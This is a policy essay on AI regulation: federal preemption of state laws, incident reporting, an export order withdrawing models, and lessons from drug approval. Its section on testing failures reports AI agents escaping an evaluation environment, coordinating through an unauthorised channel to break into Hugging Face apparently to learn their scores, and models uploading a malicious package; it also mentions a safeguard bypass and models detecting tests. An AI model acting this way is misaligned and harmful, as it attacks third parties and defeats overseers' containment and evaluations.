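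The bill is stricter about emergencies. A verifier that sees an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day.

### Which state rules would survive

The June draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. The ban would have covered more than laws on catastrophic risk. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Trahan's office named a California law on disclosing training data as one the draft would block.

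The July bill is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. States could still regulate deployers and users, protect children, apply general laws and set rules for their own agencies. This resembles the division in car law, though the boundary is less clear. The bill counts anyone who trains a model for internal use as a developer, so a hospital that fine-tunes one might be both developer and deployer.

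On 19 November Trahan announced a switch to floor preemption, under which stricter state laws would survive. The bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would replace California's 15-day deadline, but a state could keep a 24-hour deadline. It is less clear what would happen to a state law with a slower deadline but a broader definition of an incident, and Trahan has not released the full text. Obernolte has not agreed to the change, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Democrats will control both houses from January, when any bill that Congress has not passed must start again.

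Industry wants one national standard because conflicting state rules cost more to follow, especially for small firms. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes Fiefia's objection to a three-year freeze: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Uniform rules would also make it harder to learn which rules work. Researchers could measure the effect of seat-belt laws partly because states adopted them at different times.

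### Two failures during testing

The most serious AI incidents of the summer of 2026 began in developers' own tests. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the evaluation would score them.

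No customer had asked for any of this, so a rule on deployers would not have applied to anyone. Better defences at Hugging Face might have limited the damage, but OpenAI was the only party that could have kept the agents inside the test. American computer-crime law does not fit the case well, because it mainly punishes people who deliberately break into a system. Hugging Face could more plausibly have sued for negligence.

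California's SB 53 had been in force for six months, but it makes loss of control over a model reportable only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the agents' unauthorised channel might have met that test. The FRONTIER Act would require a report of any loss of control, even if no one was hurt. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan quoted Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, as saying that a system's escape from its developer's test environment that week was the kind of incident that should not stay hidden.

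Even that rule would have been slow here, because the 72 hours begin only when the developer has reason to believe an incident has occurred. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July, so OpenAI's report could have arrived as late as 23 July, ten days after the attack ended. The bill would also let members of the public report incidents, which might have brought the attack to officials' attention sooner. Neither kind of report would have contained the agents. To do that, a law would need to set standards for test environments or give someone like the bill's licensed verifier a reason to inspect those environments.

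On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one used only inside the company. Mythos 5 had also uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. Again no deployer was involved, and the people who set up the tests were best placed to prevent the breaches. The same computer-crime and negligence laws applied, with the same difficulties.

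An early report would have been more useful. If Anthropic had noticed the first breach in April and warned other developers, OpenAI could have checked its own test environment before July. Babcock & Wilcox had a similar chance to give a warning before Three Mile Island. The Anthropic and OpenAI incidents are good evidence that developer-level rules can cover dangers that use-level rules miss. They don't show that current laws reduce those dangers. California's law was already in force, and it requires companies to disclose their safety plans but not to meet a containment standard.

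### A model withdrawn without a statute for it

The American government had already acted directly against a developer that summer, without a law designed for the purpose. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It disabled both models for everyone. The order gave few details of the concern, but Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* that Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company called the flaw minor and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same thing.

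Two weeks later the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Meanwhile, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited the model to vetted partners. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

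This order was the fastest developer-level control in the record, taking effect within hours and reaching every user. But the government published no evidence of the danger, so outsiders cannot tell whether the order prevented any harm. It did cut off people who used the models to find and repair security flaws. Bullock calls the result a de facto licensing regime, improvised from powers that Congress had not designed for AI, with no due process for the company.

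The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could quickly issue a provisional order, but the order would lapse after 45 days at most, and the company could demand a hearing at which the government had to justify it. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days unless the Secretary made new findings.

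It is unclear whether the June order would have met the bill's test, which requires the government to show a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's argument that rival models had the same ability might not have helped much, because the bill's exception for public information covers only information available from a source other than an AI model of this kind. That wording avoids the weakness of a novelty trigger like the one Canada uses for crops.

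### Harm in use, and the laws that dealt with it

Most people encounter AI through a lender, an employer, an airline or a chatbot, and older laws have handled many of the resulting disputes.

| Case | What went wrong | Who answered for it | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada, 2024 | A chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about bereavement fares | The airline paid about C$800 | Negligent misrepresentation |
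| New Hampshire primary, 2024 | Calls in a cloned voice of President Biden urged Democrats not to vote | The communications regulator fined a political consultant $6 million | Rules on false caller ID |
| Pieces Technologies, 2024 | Texas alleged that the firm exaggerated the accuracy of software that summarises hospital patients' notes | The supplier agreed to disclose the software's limits | Consumer protection |
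| Earnest, 2025 | Massachusetts alleged that a student lender's automated decisions disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants | The lender agreed to pay $2.5 million | Fair lending and consumer protection |

In three of these cases the law reached the person or company that used the AI. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own words. The airline could have checked the chatbot's answers against its own fare policy far more cheaply than a model developer could, so the outcome also fits Calabresi's test.

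In the Texas case, the law reached the software's supplier rather than the hospitals using it. A hospital cannot easily test a supplier's claim about how rarely its software invents facts, while the supplier can. In 2024 a federal judge similarly allowed a job applicant to pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which supplies software for screening candidates, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. Existing sector laws can therefore reach some makers, although courts must decide how far in each case. A Senate draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office would instead cover the liability of developers and deployers in separate sections.

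Grok, the chatbot built by xAI, shows how a single company can fall under both kinds of rule. In January 2026 people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation under an online safety law into the social network X, which carried the images. The company then restricted the feature. The people who requested the images had caused the harm, but xAI could prevent much of it with one change to its product, and a platform law let Ofcom press for that change.

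These cases reached a court or regulator because somebody noticed the harm, so they overrepresent harms with an obvious victim. They also followed the damage, as in New Hampshire, where the fine came months after the vote. A jury later acquitted the consultant of criminal charges.

### From rules adopted to harm reduced

No study has yet shown that any of these AI laws has reduced harm. For the rules on developers, the first official figures will come from California, which must publish yearly summaries of incident reports from 2027. These figures will be hard to interpret, because a rise in reports could mean that models have become more dangerous or that companies have become better at noticing failures.

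The effects of rules on uses should be easier to measure, because hiring and lending produce large numbers of decisions. The EU's delay gives its regulators until December 2027 to record how often AI systems reject different groups of applicants, so they can compare those rates with the rates after the rules take effect. Colorado could compare its rejection rates with those of neighbouring states. Regulators would have to start collecting comparable records before the rules change what companies do.

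## Reviews of the analogies, tested on drug approval

Until governments have such records, arguments about AI rules will rely heavily on comparisons with other technologies, so the choice of comparison matters a lot. Some researchers have reviewed these comparisons or looked for better ones. Others have examined a popular one, the approval of new medicines, to see whether AI meets the conditions that make approval work.

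### Forty-three works on one analogy

For her review of the nuclear analogy, Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and policy papers that mentioned both AI and terms such as "arms control" or "nonproliferation". She kept those that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history or theory. She excluded works that barely engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendation about AI, or only proposed extending existing treaties to AI weapons. She found a few more works to include through reference lists.

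Hatz sorted the 43 works into four groups: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Only the last group bears directly on whether to regulate developers or users, and it is relatively new. Several writers in this group want a single outside body to oversee developers, and some want compulsory incident reports.

Her main finding is that the analogy can be useful even where AI and nuclear technology differ. It gives writers a vocabulary for rivalry between states, makes bold proposals easier to discuss, and provides warnings. For example, Soviet spies got past very tight security at the Los Alamos atomic bomb project. Toby Ord, whose work she reviews, infers from this that an AI developer should not put off safety work until just before it builds a powerful system, because rivals would learn its key ideas and stay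 close behind.

None of these benefits shows that a nuclear rule worked, or that it would work for AI. Hatz's selection may also make the analogy look more useful than it is, since a researcher who found nothing to borrow from nuclear history would be less likely to make a recommendation. Hatz herself notes the basic difficulty that nobody can observe how nuclear history would have gone under other rules.

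### A search across federal agencies

Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, noticed that earlier writers had mostly picked their case studies by intuition. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (2024), they instead scored American federal agencies on six qualities that seemed relevant to regulating advanced AI.

| Quality | What the researchers counted |
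|---|---|
| Strictness | Words such as "shall" and "must" in the agency's regulations |
| Expertise | Share of staff with a doctorate |
| Enforcement against powerful companies | Large fines since 2000 on firms now in the S&P 500 |
| Use of risk assessment | Related terms in the regulations |
| Attention to uncertainty | Related terms in the regulations |
| Attention to rare disasters | Related terms in the regulations; dropped because the results were not valid |

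They then listed the regulators in the top 5% overall. The Environmental Protection Agency came first, with almost twice the score of the Federal Reserve in second place. The list also included several other financial regulators, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Interviews with five experts gave the method some support.

The measures are crude. The FDA usually stops the sale of a dangerous product instead of fining its maker, so counting fines understates its power. When the researchers ranked individual regulations, one on growing hemp and one on train horns came near the top. Supporters of frontier rules worry about a disaster too rare to have a track record, and the researchers had to drop the quality closest to that.

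Anderson-Samways and colleagues present their list as cases to study and do not endorse any agency's approach. This caution matters because they deliberately looked for extreme cases. An official designing a strict AI regulator could learn a lot from the agencies at the top of the list. But nobody could use it to find out whether strict regulation works better than light regulation, because it leaves out light regulators and technologies that never got their own agency.

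### How the choice of cases affects the lessons

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked a group of experts for advice on governing AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, drew most of their historical lessons from three cases:

- The internet's designers built it for a small community of people who trusted each other. In 1988 a student's program, the Morris worm, infected 5 to 10% of connected machines within a day, yet many of the underlying weaknesses survived into the commercial internet.
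- Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, while paying for public statements that cast doubt on it.
- ExxonMobil's scientists predicted global warming fairly accurately, while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should act early, make companies disclose what they know about risks, and have outsiders check those disclosures. They looked for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, and in all three of their longer cases the warnings were right and the government was slow. Their shorter cases, on pesticides, building codes and seat belts, are all successes. If they had included recombinant DNA, where the early fears were probably exaggerated, or the export controls on encryption, their history would have given less support to acting early.

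The lesson about disclosure is stronger because it depends mainly on companies knowing more than the public does, which is also true of AI developers. The seat-belt example is incomplete because it focuses on the 1968 rule for carmakers rather than the later state laws that got people to wear the belts.

The law review article *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) compares SB 1047 with earlier regulations that failed to prevent harm or had bad side effects. It recommends technical expertise, adaptable rules and balanced oversight. Legislators can learn from failed rules what to avoid, but not how often regulation fails. The California report has the opposite problem because it includes no rule that did more harm than good.

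*Lessons from the Past for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a podcast from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, summarises an essay by Susan Dudley of George Washington University on commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet. She asks whether AI needs a new framework or whether existing principles and agencies can deal with some of its risks. Her cases suit the question, but all three technologies flourished, so they reveal little about technologies that failed because of regulation or the lack of it.

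Aviation also supports more than one lesson. The federal government controlled American airlines' routes and fares from 1938 to 1978, and fares fell after it stopped. It kept certifying aircraft designs and licensing pilots, and flying became much safer. A writer may therefore use aviation to argue for deregulation or for strict rules on both makers and users, depending on whether they look at fares or crashes.

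Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* that existing agencies are the most effective way to govern AI in the industries those agencies already regulate. Their only case is commercial aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration was among the top 5% in Anderson-Samways's ranking, so aviation shows what an existing agency can do when it is unusually strict and well informed. The regulators in many industries might be more like Britain's equality regulator, which told Parliament that it lacked money.

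### Famous cases, single events and growth

Technologies usually become famous because of dramatic events. Lifts make billions of passenger trips a year under routine inspection laws, but they attract little interest because fatal accidents are so rare. A debate that draws on reactors, the internet and the atomic bomb therefore leaves out most of the ordinary regulation from which researchers could learn how well rules usually work.

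A single dramatic event is also a poor test of a rule. The meltdown at Three Mile Island did not prove that licensing had failed, nor do the years since without another prove that the reforms succeeded. The same is true of famous successes, such as the FDA's handling of thalidomide, a sedative later found to cause severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide. When an American company applied to sell it in 1960, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up the application because the safety data were inadequate, and the drug never went on general sale in the United States.

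Kelsey's refusal is strong evidence that a veto can prevent a disaster. But she began asking for more data before anyone had connected the drug with birth defects, and a reviewer who demands more data will also delay some medicines that turn out to be safe. To judge the veto, a researcher would have to count both the children injured by bad drugs and the patients who die waiting for useful ones, who are much harder to identify.

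The third error, which weakens Perault's argument about the internet, is to treat a technology's growth as proof that its rules were right. Annual cigarette consumption in the United States rose from 54 per adult in 1900 to 4,345 in 1963, and the federal government did not require a health warning until 1966. Judged by growth alone, this would count as one of the century's most successful light-touch policies. A technology's decline is equally weak evidence that its rules were wrong. American nuclear power, for example, declined partly because of interest rates and poor management.

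### How a drug gets approved

Drug approval is a test case that avoids some of these errors, because regulators have used it on thousands of products over many decades. It is also a common model for AI regulation. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call the underlying method "approval regulation", in which the regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. They do not judge whether this is the best way to regulate medicines.

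A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals. It must notify the FDA before giving the drug to people, and the agency can stop the trial. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 100 volunteers and looks for a safe dose. Phase 2 gives the drug to up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 typically compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved.

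The company submits the evidence in a large dossier, and the FDA decides whether the company may sell the drug for the proposed use. The testing requirement and the veto strengthen each other. A company has to follow the agency's testing standards because it cannot sell the drug otherwise. It also wants a good reputation with the agency because much of its future profit depends on drugs still in development. The AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* similarly attributes the FDA's effectiveness to its control over market entry.

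Even a large trial can miss a rare danger. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. A trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of producing a case, but if a million people later take the drug, about 100 will suffer liver failure. The FDA therefore collects reports of side effects after approval, and it can require further trials, change the label or have the drug withdrawn.

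This later stage is the weaker one. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research. Once a company is selling a drug, it has less reason to finish a trial that might hurt sales. An AI law that approved models on the promise of later tests could lead to similar delays.

Approval also deprives patients of some medicines. In 1962, after thalidomide, Congress required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and the number of new drugs per year fell by more than half. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, blamed the law and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that drug research had also become less productive in Britain, which had not passed the same law,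 though the fall there was smaller. The American law therefore probably caused only part of the decline.

### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make approval regulation workable for medicines. Carpenter had set out most of them earlier that year in a preliminary working paper, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Four of the conditions matter most for AI.

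**A fixed product.** A pill contains the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, so the FDA can combine evidence from thousands of patients. A model changes when its developer updates it, when a customer fine-tunes it, or when someone connects it to tools. Carpenter points out that if every altered version needs approval, the regulator will have too many to examine properly, but if few do, dangerous versions will go unreviewed.

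The FDA has found a partial answer for medical software. It has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, and it can approve planned changes in advance if the manufacturer specifies how it will test them. This works because the agency can judge a change against the device's stated purpose, such as finding tumours in scans, whereas a general-purpose model isn't limited to a purpose like that.

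**Informative tests.** Toxicologists know that many drugs strain the liver and how to measure the damage. To put a probability on a harm, a researcher first needs a list of distinct things that could go wrong, and Carpenter estimates that medicine took a century or more to assemble one. AI developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with regulators' stress tests of banks. Before the 2008 crisis, those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices because their designers had not imagined it.

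Unlike a drug, an AI model may also behave differently when someone is testing it. Bommasani and colleagues report evidence that models can often detect an evaluation. Some tests are still useful, because they can show that a model has a dangerous capability, such as giving good instructions for making a pathogen. If the model fails to give them, the result is harder to interpret, because a better prompt or a new tool might succeed.

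**A point at which release can be stopped.** A company cannot easily sell an unapproved medicine on a large scale, because doctors, pharmacists and insurers would refuse to deal with it. AI has few such barriers. AI Now Institute calls them "haphazard", citing cloud services, which need certification only if they hold federal data. A government could still create a barrier for closed models, since the developer controls access, and the American export order of June 2026 showed that a government can block access even after release. An open model would have to be blocked before publication.

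Enforcement also requires officials to know that a model exists. Carpenter and Ezell think that cloud companies could detect the largest training runs, which use enormous amounts of computing power. Detection would be less reliable if methods that need less computing power let small laboratories build dangerous models.

**Harm that begins only at release.** Drug trials injure some volunteers, but they expose relatively few people, and a drug that fails is usually not sold and is of little use to a thief. But the weights of an AI model are worth stealing even before release, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage during a test, so approval before sale would have come too late to prevent it.

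Drug law suggests a possible remedy, because a company also needs clearance earlier, before it tests a drug on people. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs or for the data centres that hold the models. But a regulator would have even less evidence when considering a training run than when considering a release, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Regulators would need less foresight to write rules on how a developer contains its tests.

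Closed frontier models therefore meet the third condition, but frontier AI meets the others only in part. Carpenter and Ezell warn that this could change as testing improves or the industry develops. Carpenter also suggests that governments could try parts of the system without creating a whole agency, because AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields. One such experiment would be to require tests without giving regulators a veto, but developers would then lack the incentive that makes drug companies test so thoroughly.

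### Who decides how a drug is used

The FDA approves a drug for the uses listed on its label, but doctors may generally prescribe it for others, which is called off-label use. The agency regulates the manufacturer and leaves medical practice mostly to the states, which license doctors and can discipline them, and to the courts, where injured patients can sue. Drug law therefore combines a developer-level rule with use-level rules.

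Doctors may prescribe a drug for uses the FDA has not approved, but the manufacturer may not market it for them. Courts have, however, protected some truthful statements about such uses. In 2004 Warner-Lambert, a subsidiary of Pfizer, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $430 million for promoting the epilepsy drug Neurontin for other conditions, such as bipolar disorder. Without this limit, a company could win approval for one easily proven use and then market the drug for any other.

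Doctors often prescribe drugs off-label, meaning for uses the FDA has not approved. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, examined American prescriptions for 160 common drugs in 2001. They found that 21% were off-label and that 73% of those, or about 15% of all the prescriptions, had little or no scientific support.

Some prescribing for unapproved uses benefits patients. Companies have often not tested their drugs on children, for example, so a doctor limited to approved uses would have few treatments to offer a child. A manufacturer also has little reason to pay for trials of a new use once the drug's patent has expired.

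But off-label use also carries more risk on average. *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (Eguale and colleagues, 2016) followed about 46,000 patients in Quebec and found that harmful side effects were 44% more frequent when doctors prescribed off-label, after adjusting for differences between patients. When strong evidence supported the off-label use, however, the rate was close to that for approved uses. The danger seems to come more from the lack of evidence than from the lack of approval. Doctors may also try unproven uses on sicker patients, which the adjustment might not fully capture.

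The weight-loss treatment "fen-phen" shows how the harm can build up. The FDA had approved fenfluramine and phentermine only separately, but doctors prescribed them together. In 1996 Americans filled more than 18 million prescriptions for the two drugs. In July 1997, doctors at the Mayo Clinic and elsewhere reported heart-valve disease in 24 women who had taken the combination, and in September the makers of fenfluramine and a related drug withdrew them at the FDA's request. State supervision of doctors had not prevented the problem, but once other doctors reported it, the federal regulator could act against the product nationwide.

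States have sometimes controlled prescribing more effectively. Florida had many clinics that sold opioid painkillers to almost anyone, and from 2010 the state tightened its rules for these clinics and had police raid them. *Decline in Drug Overdose Deaths After State Policy Changes* (Johnson et al., 2014) reports that deaths involving the opioid oxycodone fell by 52% in two years. The decline cannot be attributed to Florida's measures alone, because the manufacturer of OxyContin, the best-known brand of oxycodone, also made its pills harder to crush in 2010.

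Under this arrangement, an AI developer would prove its model safe for some stated uses, and professionals would take responsibility for the rest. A hospital could plausibly accept that responsibility, since it employs licensed staff and a regulator already inspects it. But developers sell general-purpose models for almost any task, so nearly every use would be off-label unless they tested thousands of uses. And when a family uses a chatbot at home, the developer is the only professional involved, with no equivalent of the doctor, who is trained to judge the evidence and can lose a licence for ignoring it.
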